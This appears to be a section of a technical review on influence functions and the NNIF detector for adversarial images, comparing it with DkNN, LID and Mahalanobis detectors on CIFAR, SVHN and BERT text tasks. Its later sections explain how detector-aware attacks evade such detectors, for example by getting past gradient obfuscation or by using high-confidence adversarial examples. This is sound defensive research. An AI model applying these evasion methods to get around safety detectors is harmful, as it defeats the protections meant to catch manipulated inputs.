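One example among 50,000 usually matters far less than one among three. But when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more, a single example can supply much of the curvature in some direction. Rubinstein and Hopkins trained simple linear classifiers on fixed embeddings, including those of CIFAR-10 cats and dogs, and removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. Influence functions typically underestimated the effect of the removal, while the rescaled version came close.

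### Why the most influential examples may not be the nearest

The last layer of a classifier shows how influence differs from nearness. This layer multiplies the embedding by a set of weights for each class and turns the results into probabilities. With the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient for one class's weights is the prediction error times the embedding:

∇L = (p − y) · embedding

Here p is the probability the network gives to the class, and y is 1 if the class is the example's label and 0 if it isn't. If we leave out the Hessian, the influence of a training image is minus the product of two numbers. One measures how well the training image's errors match the input's errors, and the other is the dot product of their embeddings, which measures how similar the embeddings are.

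Suppose a network gives an input a 90% probability of being a panda and 10% of being a school bus. Its errors are −0.1 and +0.1. Two training images of pandas have embeddings of the same length as the input's, so a larger dot product means a closer neighbour.

- Image A is close, with a dot product of 10, and the network already gives it a 99% probability of being a panda. Its influence is −(0.002 × 10) = −0.02.
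- Image B is further away, with a dot product of 4, and the network gives it only a 50% probability of being a panda. Its influence is −(0.1 × 4) = −0.4.

Image B is 20 times as influential as the closer image A. The network has already learned A, so giving A more weight would barely change the prediction.

The inverse Hessian can even reverse the sign of a training example's influence. Koh and Liang trained a linear classifier to separate handwritten 1s from 7s and calculated how each training example influenced the prediction for a test picture of a 7. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every 7 in the training set was helpful and every 1 was harmful. With the full formula, many of the 7s were harmful, because giving them more weight would have changed the parameters in a way that lowered the classifier's score for 7 on the test picture.

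A training image from a different class can also help a prediction. Koh and Liang trained the last layer of Inception, a large image network, on 900 pictures of dogs and 900 of fish. Some of the training images that most helped it recognise a particular fish were dogs with very different embeddings. The errors on a dog and a fish have opposite signs. If their embeddings also point in opposite directions after accounting for curvature, the two minus signs cancel and the dog is helpful.

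### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the loss has second derivatives, and that the Hessian has an inverse. Koh and Liang ensure that the inverse exists by assuming that the training loss is strictly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point.

Deep networks usually break all three assumptions. Developers often stop training before the network reaches a minimum. Many networks contain units whose slope changes abruptly at zero. And a network with more parameters than training examples can have many equally good solutions, with directions between them along which the training loss doesn't change. The Hessian then has no inverse, so the original formula is undefined, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out.

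To reduce these problems, researchers usually add a small number λ to each diagonal entry of the Hessian, which is known as damping. They may also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a related measure of curvature that is never negative for the usual losses. Koh and Liang found that smoothing helped when the loss had sharp corners. On a linear classifier, the formula greatly overestimated the effect of removing examples when they used the original loss, but after they smoothed it slightly, the predicted and true effects had a correlation of 0.95.

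Koh and Liang also tested influence functions on a small convolutional network that had not reached a minimum. They separately removed each of the 100 training images with the most influence on a misclassified digit and trained the network further. The predicted and true changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. But this network had only 2,616 parameters, while modern image networks have millions.

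### How estimates compare with retraining

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found that this success did not carry over reliably to larger networks. Basu and colleagues began with tiny networks for classifying flowers. They used the exact Hessian for these, so errors in the estimates can't come from approximating it. They measured how well the estimates agreed with retraining by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both put the training examples in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Increasing a network's width from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

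For larger networks, they took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on a test image and retrained the network without each one in turn. The table gives the Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay, for the test image with the highest loss and one with median loss.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
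|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Influence estimates mostly became less accurate as networks got deeper, and their accuracy varied a lot with the test image. Weight decay didn't always help. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18's correlation for the highest-loss image was 0.69 without weight decay and 0.42 with it. Correlations were also poor on CIFAR-100 and below 0.15 for two test images on ImageNet.

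The ImageNet figures may reflect a problem with the test as much as with the estimates. When Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet network for two more passes through the data with no images removed, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) also re-examined the metrics and procedures for checking influence functions.

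### A different question from retraining

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae et al., 2022) divides the disagreement between influence function estimates and actual retraining into five parts.

- **Starting point.** Retraining usually starts from the network's initial parameters and may reach a different solution, while influence functions describe changes near the existing one.
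- **Damping.** Adding λ to the Hessian has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the existing parameters.
- **Unfinished training.** If the network has not reached a minimum, some of the change after retraining comes from the additional training.
- **Straight-line approximation.** The formula ignores how the effect bends as the weight on an example changes.
- **Solver error.** In practice, researchers only approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient.

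The first three accounted for most of the disagreement. Bae and colleagues therefore defined a new target that includes them, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the set of parameters θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) − ε·L(z, θ) + (λ/2)·‖θ − θˢ‖²

where θˢ are the parameters of the trained network. The first term keeps the network's outputs on the training examples close to what they are now, and Dᵢ measures how far the output on example i has moved. The second rewards a higher loss on the example in question, as if the network were forgetting it. The third keeps the parameters close to their present values.

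Influence estimates correlated much more strongly with the PBRF than with retraining. For a ResNet-20 on MNIST, the correlation was 0.09 with retraining from the initial parameters, 0.02 with retraining from the trained parameters, and 0.81 with the PBRF. For AlexNet, the figures were −0.16, 0.51 and 0.99. Each comparison used only 20 training examples chosen at random, so most of them probably had little effect to measure.

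These correlations show that the formula estimates how the existing network would change if it were made to forget one example while otherwise staying as close as possible to its current state. They don't show that the formula predicts retraining any better, because Bae and colleagues designed the PBRF around what the formula computes. The estimate may be more relevant to a detector than the result of retraining, because the detector protects the network in use, not a retrained one.

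### What newer work finds

Research since 2025 suggests that removing training data has predictable effects on deep networks, but that the usual approximations estimate them poorly. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculated influence exactly by following the effect of each example's weight through every step of training. They removed random sets of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and retrained a small ResNet with the same initial parameters and order of examples. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods.

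MAGIC requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to changes in the weights, and for each test input it takes three to five times as long as training the network. That is too slow to run on every image a detector checks. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes a method intended to recover the same information for many inputs at once.

Part of the disagreement with retraining is also due to chance, since two training runs on the same data can produce different networks. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies how removing an example changes the distribution of networks that training can produce. Some examples hardly affect the average prediction but greatly affect how much predictions vary between runs. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the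 result of following an example's effect through a long enough training run, even if the loss is not convex. This helps explain why the formula works at all on deep networks. But the weak results of existing methods in the MAGIC tests suggest that real training runs may be far from the long-training limit, or that approximating the Hessian loses a lot of accuracy.

Another way to check influence functions is to see whether the examples they select are relevant. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this with small language models in *Under the Influence*. They removed every sentence they could find with a certain grammatical feature, such as a reflexive pronoun ("himself"), and trained a second model on the rest. They then took test sentences that only the model trained on all the data handled correctly, and checked whether the ten most influential training sentences contained the feature.

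The share that did was as high as 86% for one feature, but only 30% for reflexives, where a simple word-matching search reached 100%. It was at most 35% for facts, such as which city is a country's capital. Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could support "the boy hurt himself". Sindlinger and colleagues tested three versions of influence, and the one that left out the Hessian did worst.

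### Does a detector need accurate estimates?

A detector needs scores that differ consistently between clean and attacked inputs, but those scores don't have to predict the effect of removing a training example. NNIF, for instance, uses influence only to pick out the most helpful and most harmful training examples, and does not use the sizes of the scores.

The structure of the formula gives some reason to think rough estimates could be enough. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) points out that only the test gradient depends on the test input. The other part, H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂), is the same for a clean image and its attacked copy. A poor approximation to the Hessian therefore distorts both sets of scores, but a difference between them may remain. The distortions don't cancel exactly, because the error is multiplied by a different gradient for each image.

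The same paper shows that a small change to an input can cause a large change in the influences on its prediction, and that this effect gets worse as inputs get larger. This sensitivity is a flaw when influences are used to explain a prediction. A detector could benefit from it, but only if attacks disturb the influences more than harmless changes such as camera noise or a slightly different crop. Otherwise it would cause false alarms.

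The evidence on accuracy is also mixed for the examples and inputs that matter most to a detector. In the small network that Basu and colleagues tested, estimates were much more accurate for the most influential training images than for those with lower scores, which suits a detector that uses only the most influential ones. But estimates were usually less accurate for test images with a median loss than for the test image with the highest loss, and most clean inputs have a low loss. The list of influential examples may therefore be least reliable for ordinary inputs, which the detector has to let through.

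If rough estimates are enough, a detector may not need the inverse Hessian. Without it, the score for the last layer is the match between prediction errors multiplied by the similarity between embeddings, which takes far less computation. The results on handwritten 7s and on language models suggest that the Hessian helps to identify which examples matter, but neither experiment involved detecting attacks. Researchers would have to run the same detector with and without the inverse Hessian to find out whether it helps there.

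## How does NNIF combine neighbours and influence, and how well does it detect attacks?

NNIF finds the training examples that most influenced a prediction and checks how close they are to the input in embedding space. Cohen and colleagues expected the most helpful examples to be close to a clean input but far from an attacked one. In their tests on small images, NNIF beat DkNN, LID and a third detector against most attacks made without knowledge of the detector, sometimes by a wide margin. It did worse on CIFAR-100 against two attacks that make very small changes. The best-scoring version also lost much of its lead on attacks it hadn't been trained on.

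### From influence scores to a verdict

NNIF takes five steps to check an input.

1. Run the input through the network and keep its embedding and predicted label.
2. Use the influence function to score each training example by its effect on the loss for that label.
3. Select the M most helpful examples and the M most harmful ones.
4. Sort the training examples by their distance from the input in embedding space. For each selected example, record its rank in this list (1 for the nearest) and its straight-line distance from the input.
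5. Give these 4M numbers to a logistic regression, which returns the probability that the input is an attack.

The 4M numbers are the ranks and distances of the helpful and harmful examples. To train the logistic regression, Cohen and colleagues attacked a set of validation images and calculated these numbers for the clean and attacked versions. NNIF can also use several layers of the network, repeating step 4 at each layer for the same selected examples.

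In an invented example with 1,000 training images and M set to 3, the network labels a clean picture "panda" and its attacked copy "school bus".

| | Clean image ("panda") | Attacked copy ("school bus") |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of helpful examples | 4, 11, 19 | 95, 160, 240 |
| Distances of helpful examples | 1.2, 1.5, 1.7 | 4.1, 4.9, 5.6 |
| Ranks of harmful examples | 420, 610, 780 | 380, 560, 820 |
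| Distances of harmful examples | 7.9, 8.8, 9.6 | 6.0, 6.9, 8.1 |

The distances to the helpful examples add up to 4.4 for the clean image and 14.6 for the attacked copy, so a threshold of 8 on that sum would separate them. The ranks of the harmful examples are high in both columns, so they are of little use for telling the two images apart. A real logistic regression learns a separate weight for each of the 12 numbers.

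The difference probably arises because the examples that support a label mostly belong to that class. Training draws the images of a class together in the last layers, so a clean panda has the helpful pandas close by. The attack moves the copy just far enough to change its label, and the buses that support the new label are still some distance away. DkNN would also detect the copy if most of its neighbours were still pandas. But NNIF could detect it even if its nearest neighbours were all buses, as long as the most helpful buses were further away than they would be for a real bus.

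The helpful examples don't have to be the nearest ones, even for a clean image. As the panda example in the previous section showed, a close training image that the network has already learned well can have almost no influence. For NNIF to work, the helpful examples only have to be noticeably closer for clean inputs than for attacked ones.

### Which label and which sign

The pseudocode for NNIF could confuse anyone who tries to rebuild the method. It passes each image to the influence function with a label y, which looks like the true label, but the text makes clear that Cohen and colleagues use the network's own prediction.

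The second is the sign of the influence score. Cohen and colleagues print Koh and Liang's formula, in which a negative score means that an example is helpful, but their pseudocode sorts the scores and treats the largest as the most helpful. The pseudocode is consistent with the Darkon library, which NNIF uses to calculate its scores. Neosapience's *Source code for darkon.influence.influence* (2017) leaves out the formula's minus sign, and according to its documentation, a negative value means a bad effect on the test loss, so the largest scores do belong to the helpful examples.

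Following the printed formula and the pseudocode together would swap the helpful and harmful groups. This would affect a detector that uses only the helpful examples, but not one that uses both groups, because the logistic regression learns its weights from the data regardless of what the groups are called.

### How the tests worked

Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They used 49,000 images to train each network, 1,000 to train and tune the detectors, and 10,000 to test them. They discarded every validation and test image that the network misclassified, then attacked the rest with FGSM, JSMA, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, PGD and EAD. To save time, they scored the influence of only 10,000 randomly chosen training images on each test image.

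The experiments compared NNIF with DkNN, LID and the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an input lies from the average of the nearest class, allowing for how the class data spread out. DkNN used only the last hidden layer, while the other three, including NNIF, used all the layers. The table gives the AUCs.

| Dataset | Attack | DkNN | LID | Mahalanobis | NNIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
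| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 87.81% | 98.18% | 99.80% | 99.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | JSMA | 95.37% | 95.74% | 99.56% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 95.82% | 95.80% | 97.49% | 99.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 96.88% | 97.82% | 96.48% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 86.83% | 93.24% | 94.74% | 98.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | EAD | 85.20% | 83.46% | 89.41% | 95.09% |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 93.65% | 92.33% | 99.87% | 99.96% |
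| CIFAR-100 | JSMA | 83.46% | 78.63% | 96.44% | 97.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | DeepFool | 76.71% | 51.61% | 62.05% | 77.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | Carlini-Wagner | 93.77% | 67.83% | 74.43% | 96.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 73.78% | 73.71% | 78.53% | 96.60% |
| CIFAR-100 | EAD | 78.42% | 51.11% | 62.93% | 74.86% |

On SVHN, NNIF's AUC was at least 96.18% against every attack. Across the three datasets, it had the highest AUC in 14 of the 18 comparisons and tied for the highest in another. Its largest lead was in detecting PGD on CIFAR-100, where its AUC was 18 points higher than the Mahalanobis detector's.

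NNIF did less well against DeepFool and EAD on CIFAR-100. It beat DkNN by less than half a point on DeepFool and lost to it on EAD. Both attacks make small changes, and CIFAR-100 is harder to classify: the network labelled only 68% of its clean test images correctly. If a network hasn't separated its classes well, a clean image may lie almost as far from its helpful examples as an attacked one does.

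Using only the last hidden layer, instead of all the layers, raised NNIF's AUC against DeepFool on CIFAR-100 by seven points, to 84.20%. But it lowered the AUC against FGSM on CIFAR-10 by 12 points, to 87.75%, the lowest of the four detectors. The best choice of layers therefore depends on the attack, which a defender doesn't know in advance.

The same is true of the detector as a whole. Each figure in the table comes from a logistic regression trained and tested on the same attack, with M also chosen for that attack. On CIFAR-10, M ranged from 50 for FGSM to 500 for EAD. With M at 500, the logistic regression has 2,000 inputs per layer but at most about 1,870 training images, so it can easily pick up accidental patterns. It still did well on new images under the same attack, but it may have learned details that don't carry over to other attacks.

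### Which of the four groups matters

Cohen and colleagues also trained detectors on each group of features separately. These are some of the AUCs on CIFAR-10, using only the last hidden layer:

| Features | FGSM | JSMA | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks of harmful examples | 51.40% | 51.93% | 66.14% | 53.14% |
| Distances of harmful examples | 78.99% | 83.23% | 82.11% | 89.97% |
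| Ranks of helpful examples | 64.85% | 85.27% | 98.27% | 81.91% |
| Distances of helpful examples | 84.19% | 97.41% | 99.79% | 97.27% |
| Distances of both | 86.74% | 97.54% | 99.82% | 98.81% |
| All four groups | 87.75% | 97.67% | 99.82% | 99.05% |

The distances of the helpful examples account for most of NNIF's detection performance. The other three groups of features add only 0.03 points against DeepFool. They add 1.8 points against Carlini-Wagner and 3.6 against FGSM, and most of that gain comes from the distances of the harmful examples.

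The ranks of the harmful examples are nearly useless for detecting attacks. Cohen and colleagues explain that the most harmful examples never belong to a clean image's class and rarely belong to the class an attacked image is mistaken for, so they rank as distant neighbours in both cases.

Because detection depends so much on the distances to the helpful examples, Cohen and colleagues suggest that a developer could replace the logistic regression with a simple threshold on those distances, which would leave no learned weights for an attacker to steal. Judging by the table, this would weaken detection slightly against DeepFool and more against FGSM.

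These tests show which numbers are useful, but not that influence functions are needed to get them. If most of the helpful examples belong to the predicted class, their distance from the input partly measures how far the input is from that class. A random sample of training images with the predicted label might do nearly as well, and finding it would take far less computation. DkNN's success on CIFAR-10 gives some reason to suspect this. Its best k there was between 4,800 and 5,000, close to the roughly 4,900 training images in each class. With so many neighbours, DkNN in effect checks whether the predicted class as a whole is the nearest one, and it reached an AUC of 95.82% against DeepFool without using influence.

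The ablation doesn't include a detector that uses random examples of the predicted class or one that leaves out the inverse Hessian, so it doesn't show whether NNIF needs accurate influence estimates.

### Attacks that the detector has not seen

A deployed detector has to handle attacks missing from its training data. To test this, Cohen and colleagues trained each detector only on FGSM images and then ran it on the other five attacks. With only the last hidden layer, NNIF did best against four of the five on all three datasets. The Mahalanobis detector did best against the fifth, JSMA.

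Most of this advantage disappeared when all the layers were used. The table gives the average AUC over the five unseen attacks, calculated from the published figures.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, last layer | CIFAR-10, all layers | CIFAR-100, last layer | CIFAR-100, all layers | SVHN, last layer | SVHN, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN | 91.0% | not used | 74.8% | not used | 86.3% | not used |
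| LID | 92.1% | 84.9% | 63.8% | 59.7% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 88.8% | 84.0% | 69.5% | 58.7% | 89.0% | 88.4% |
| NNIF | 94.5% | 81.7% | 81.0% | 77.9% | 94.7% | 81.4% |

On CIFAR-10, NNIF fell from first place to last. Its AUC dropped from 97.98% to 79.84% against DeepFool and from 86.95% to 70.02% against EAD. It still led on CIFAR-100, but with AUCs of only about 64% against DeepFool and EAD.

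The extra layers probably help the logistic regression recognise FGSM in particular. FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full amount allowed, which may leave a strong trace in the early layers that attacks with smaller or more selective changes don't. A detector that relies on this trace will be almost perfect against FGSM and much weaker against other attacks.

The detector that reaches an AUC of 99.96% against FGSM on CIFAR-10 uses all the layers, while the one that transfers well to other attacks uses only the last layer and reaches just 87.75% against FGSM. No version tested achieved both the higher AUC and good transfer. For an operator who can't predict the attack, the last-layer version seems the better choice, and its scores are a better guide to expected performance than the main results.

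FGSM is also a simple attack, and a developer could train on several attacks at once. The transfer tests don't cover that, so NNIF might generalise better with more varied training than these averages suggest.

### Have other researchers repeated the results?

The NNIF scores in *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) appear to be copied from Cohen and colleagues, so they add no new evidence about NNIF. They match the original scores to the second decimal place, and there are none for AutoAttack, which Cohen and colleagues hadn't tested. Wang, Li and colleagues used the same type of network and the same datasets, and kept NNIF's original settings because retraining it would have taken too long.

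Wang and colleagues reran the other detectors, and some of the results were very different. Against Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-100, they measured AUCs of 99.34% for LID and 97.95% for the Mahalanobis detector, compared with 67.83% and 74.43% in the original tests. Both new figures are higher than NNIF's 96.51%. They come from different attacked images made with different software, so they don't prove that NNIF is worse. But NNIF's lead of more than 20 points over these two detectors in the original tests may be due more to the test conditions than to the method.

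By contrast, DkNN's AUC against DeepFool on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.82% in the original tests to 76.91% in the new ones. A probable cause is the number of neighbours, since Wang and colleagues set k to 100, while Cohen and colleagues had used 4,900.

NNIF's lead on DeepFool held up better. In the new tests on CIFAR-100, LID and the Mahalanobis detector reached 61.05% and 65.99%, well below NNIF's 77.17%. However, Wang and colleagues' own detector, a small neural network that learns directly from the classifier's layer outputs, reached 94.52% against DeepFool and 94.39% against EAD. The layer outputs evidently contain enough information to detect these attacks, though NNIF misses much of it.

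In *What Learned Representations and Influence Functions Can Tell Us About Adversarial Examples*, Tonni and Dras (2023) adapted NNIF to the language model BERT and tested it on two text tasks. The first was to tell whether a film review from the IMDB collection is positive or negative. The second, MultiNLI, was to tell whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One attack added typing errors to words, and the other replaced words with synonyms.

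The detectors' training and test sets each contained equal numbers of clean and attacked texts, so guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the share of texts that each detector classified correctly.

| Task | Attack | LID | Mahalanobis | Best detector designed for text | NNIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Typing errors | 81.4% | 91.7% | 89.4% | 100% |
| Film reviews | Synonyms | 67.5% | 81.5% | 88.8% | 89.9% |
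| Sentence pairs | Typing errors | 70.4% | 69.7% | 75.0% | 74.5% |
| Sentence pairs | Synonyms | 58.4% | 62.1% | 69.7% | 73.5% |

NNIF came first in three of the four tests and a close second in the other, where the winning detector had more training data. These results are good evidence that the method works outside the original experiments. Its perfect score on reviews is less impressive because the attack could put errors into up to half the words. On sentence pairs, NNIF got about one text in four wrong.

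The text experiments also give some evidence on whether influence is needed. Another detector, MDRE, measures the distance from a text to its nearest training examples with the same predicted label, using four language models instead of one. This is close to the comparison missing from the image tests. MDRE was right about 84.6% of the time on reviews with typing errors and 70.3% on reviews with synonyms, well below NNIF. The two detectors differ in other ways, including how many examples they look at, but the gap suggests that influence selects more informative examples than nearness within a class does.

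Tonni and Dras tested this more directly on 1,000 pairs of clean and attacked texts. For each text, they found the most influential training examples and the nearest ones, and plotted them on two-dimensional maps. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the points selected for the clean text from those selected for its attacked copy. For reviews attacked with synonyms, the classifier was right 78.1% of the time using the influential examples and 56.4% using the neighbours. Influence also did better in two of the other three cases, but for sentence pairs attacked with synonyms both figures were about 56%. These figures are only a rough guide, because flattening embeddings onto a map distorts the distances between them.

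On text, NNIF mostly improved as M rose, and Tonni and Dras used 500 throughout. In the image experiments on CIFAR-100, the best values were between 30 and 50. Tonni and Dras couldn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that each CIFAR-100 class has only about 490 training images, while each class in the film-review task has thousands of reviews, so a large M on CIFAR-100 would soon include irrelevant examples.

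### What the tests leave out

The most important gap in the evaluation is that, before calculating the AUCs, Cohen and colleagues removed the clean images that the network misclassified. This excluded about 8% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 32% of the CIFAR-100 ones. A deployed detector would have to judge these images too. They are likely to look suspicious because a misclassified image, like an attacked one, has a label that doesn't fit and may lie far from the training examples that support that label.

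If a detector flagged 5% of the correctly classified CIFAR-100 images and half of the misclassified ones, its false positive rate over all clean images would be about 19%. The 50% is invented for illustration. Cohen and colleagues plotted the distances for misclassified images but didn't report how many a detector would flag. Tonni and Dras also kept only correctly classified texts, so their results don't show how often a detector would flag misclassified ones either.

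NNIF may also raise false alarms on images with harmless changes, such as blur or grain. Its training set has no noisy images, unlike the one Ma and colleagues used for LID, so its logistic regression isn't trained to classify such images as normal. The tests don't measure how often it flags them. AUC alone also doesn't show how many attacks NNIF would catch at the very low false positive rates needed when attacks are rare.

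Detection also depends on the strength of the attack. Wang and colleagues report NNIF's FGSM score at a limit of 0.1, a tenth of the full pixel range. When they lowered the limit to 8/255, about a third as much, DkNN's AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 80.35% to 68.17% and LID's from 99.99% to 97.51%. They don't report NNIF's score at the lower limit. The original tests also didn't include Carlini-Wagner attacks at increasing confidence settings, which Lu and colleagues used to expose LID's weakness. If NNIF works because an attacked image stops just inside its new class, an attack that pushes the image further could bring it close to its helpful examples and evade detection. An attacker who knows about NNIF can aim for this directly.

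Finally, the images in these tests are 32 pixels wide and high, and none of the datasets has more than 100 classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and networks trained on it usually take images with about 50 times as many pixels. Influence scores also become more sensitive to small changes as inputs get larger, which could help or hurt NNIF.

Having more classes may be the bigger problem. NNIF's AUC against DeepFool fell from 99.32% on CIFAR-10 to 77.17% on CIFAR-100, and its AUC against EAD fell from 95.09% to 74.86%, although it stayed at 99.96% against FGSM. Newer detectors have had similar trouble. The method in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) matches or beats LID and the Mahalanobis detector in easier cases, such as FGSM on CIFAR-10. It falls behind the Mahalanobis detector against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-100, probably because it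 has to estimate covariances among many features across many classes.

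## Do these detectors survive an attacker who knows about them?

DkNN and LID do not survive an attacker who knows about them, at least on the datasets researchers have tried. A detector-aware attack cut DkNN's accuracy on handwritten digits from 98.83% to 17.44%. LID labelled 97% of one set of adversarial images as clean, even though the attack that produced them was not designed to evade it. Cohen and colleagues tested NNIF with an attack too weak to support their conclusion that NNIF is robust to such an attacker. Even that attack lowered NNIF's accuracy by 19 percentage points on one of three datasets.

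### NNIF's own test

Cohen and colleagues gave the attacker the network's weights, the training data and a description of NNIF, but not the fitted weights of its logistic regression. They adapted the Carlini-Wagner attack to change the label while keeping the image's embedding close to the training examples most helpful for the original image. In this test, NNIF used only the ranks and distances of the helpful examples in the last hidden layer.

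The table gives each detector's accuracy, which is the share of inputs it correctly labelled as clean or attacked. It also shows how often each attack fooled the classifier without a detector.

| Dataset | Attack | Fooled the classifier | DkNN | LID | Mahalanobis | NNIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Detector-unaware | 94.46% | 93.45% | 91.43% | 90.70% | 91.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | Detector-aware | 86.31% | 90.99% | 89.74% | 92.29% | 90.81% |
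| CIFAR-100 | Detector-unaware | 98.90% | 87.42% | 61.37% | 64.16% | 85.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | Detector-aware | 99.10% | 94.16% | 66.05% | 51.98% | 91.15% |
| SVHN | Detector-unaware | 95.69% | 91.03% | 87.91% | 93.24% | 94.65% |
| SVHN | Detector-aware | 45.96% | 65.59% | 70.21% | 77.23% | 75.21% |

NNIF lost about one point on CIFAR-10 and 19 on SVHN, and it gained almost six on CIFAR-100. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the detectors faced harder images on SVHN. The new attack fooled the classifier on only 46% of the test images, and those may have been the hardest to judge. The other three detectors lost 16 to 25 points on the same images, which fits this explanation.

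For CIFAR-100, Cohen and colleagues point out that the attack targets only the distances to the helpful examples, while NNIF also uses their ranks. Without the ranks, the detector's accuracy fell from 74.09% under the ordinary attack to 65.48% under the new one. Removing the ranks made almost no difference on the other two datasets. The CIFAR-100 result counts against the simpler detector they proposed elsewhere in the paper, which uses only a threshold on the distances.

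A detector with 75% accuracy may also miss many attacks. If half the inputs are clean and the detector wrongly flags 5% of them, it catches only about 55% of the attacks.

### Why this is weak evidence

The attack kept images close to the wrong training examples. If it changes a panda image's label to "school bus", NNIF measures the image's distance from the most helpful buses, but the attack keeps the image close to the most helpful pandas. This makes the label harder to change, which may be why the attack failed so often on SVHN. It may also leave the image further from the buses and so easier to detect, which could explain the gain on CIFAR-100.

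Cohen and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They write that the attack should in theory have used the neighbours of the attacked image, but they saw no feasible way to do that with a gradient-based attack. They also fixed the list of helpful examples before the attack began, although the real list changes during the attack because the influence scores depend on the image and its predicted label.

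The test covers one layer, while most of NNIF's best scores came from using all of them. Extra layers might make the detector harder to fool, but this experiment doesn't test that. Cohen and colleagues also ran the new attack on their validation images, which they normally use to train the detectors. This suggests they trained each detector on the attack they were testing, an advantage a real defender wouldn't have.

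### When a failed attack proves little

The 46% success rate on SVHN is itself a warning sign. The Carlini-Wagner attack tries to keep its changes small but has no fixed limit on their size, so it should be able to fool almost any classifier on almost any image. When it fails, the search probably got stuck.

Most strong attacks search by following a gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would alter the score the attacker cares about. Ranks don't provide this guidance because they change only in jumps. If a training example is the 12th nearest to an image, it stays 12th while the image moves a little, and then suddenly becomes 11th. Between jumps the gradient is zero. Any step that picks items from a list, such as choosing the k nearest neighbours or the M most helpful examples, has the same problem and is called non-differentiable.

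A gradient-based attack can therefore fail against a detector even if many small changes would fool it, so a failed attack doesn't show that no such changes exist. An attacker can also often remove the obstacle by replacing the jump with a smooth curve that roughly follows it.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how often this misleads researchers. They examined nine defences from a single conference whose papers claimed, or reported results suggesting, that they resisted an attacker with full knowledge of the network and the defence. Seven relied on missing or misleading gradients. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

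Ma and colleagues had tested LID, one of the six, against an attacker who knew the network and how to compute LID, and who tried to lower the LID score while changing the label. They used 1,000 images from each dataset. When they measured LID at one layer, the attack failed on 100% of the MNIST images, 95.7% of the CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of the SVHN images. When they measured it at all layers, the attack failed on every image. They concluded that including LID in the attack's goal did not make detection harder.

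Athalye and colleagues found instead that the search got stuck because the attack moved the image according to its current neighbours, and other training images replaced those neighbours as the image moved. The direction that seemed to lower the score was therefore often wrong.

They then ignored the detector and made high-confidence adversarial examples, which the network assigns to the wrong class by a wide margin. They changed no pixel by more than 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2%. The LID detector had stopped every attack in its original detector-aware test, but it passed 97% of these attacked images as clean, almost the same as the 98% of unmodified images it passed.

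Training a detector on the attack it will face helps somewhat, but the LID detectors that Lu and colleagues trained on high-confidence adversarial images still missed more than half of such images on CIFAR-10. Ma and colleagues told Athalye and colleagues that they had meant LID as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence.

These results raise the question of whether a high LID is a property of adversarial examples in general or a by-product of certain attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner had bypassed all ten of the earlier detectors they tested, and concluded that the properties researchers had believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples were not intrinsic after all.

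### DkNN under a series of better attacks

Researchers have attacked DkNN several times, and the results depended heavily on the quality of the attack. Papernot and McDaniel themselves ran the first test with an attacker who knew about the detector. This attacker also knew the training set and tried to make an image's first-layer output resemble that of a training image from another class. The attack changed DkNN's answer on 19.6% of MNIST images, with a limit of 0.3 on the change to any pixel, and on 70.0% of SVHN images, with a limit of 0.1.

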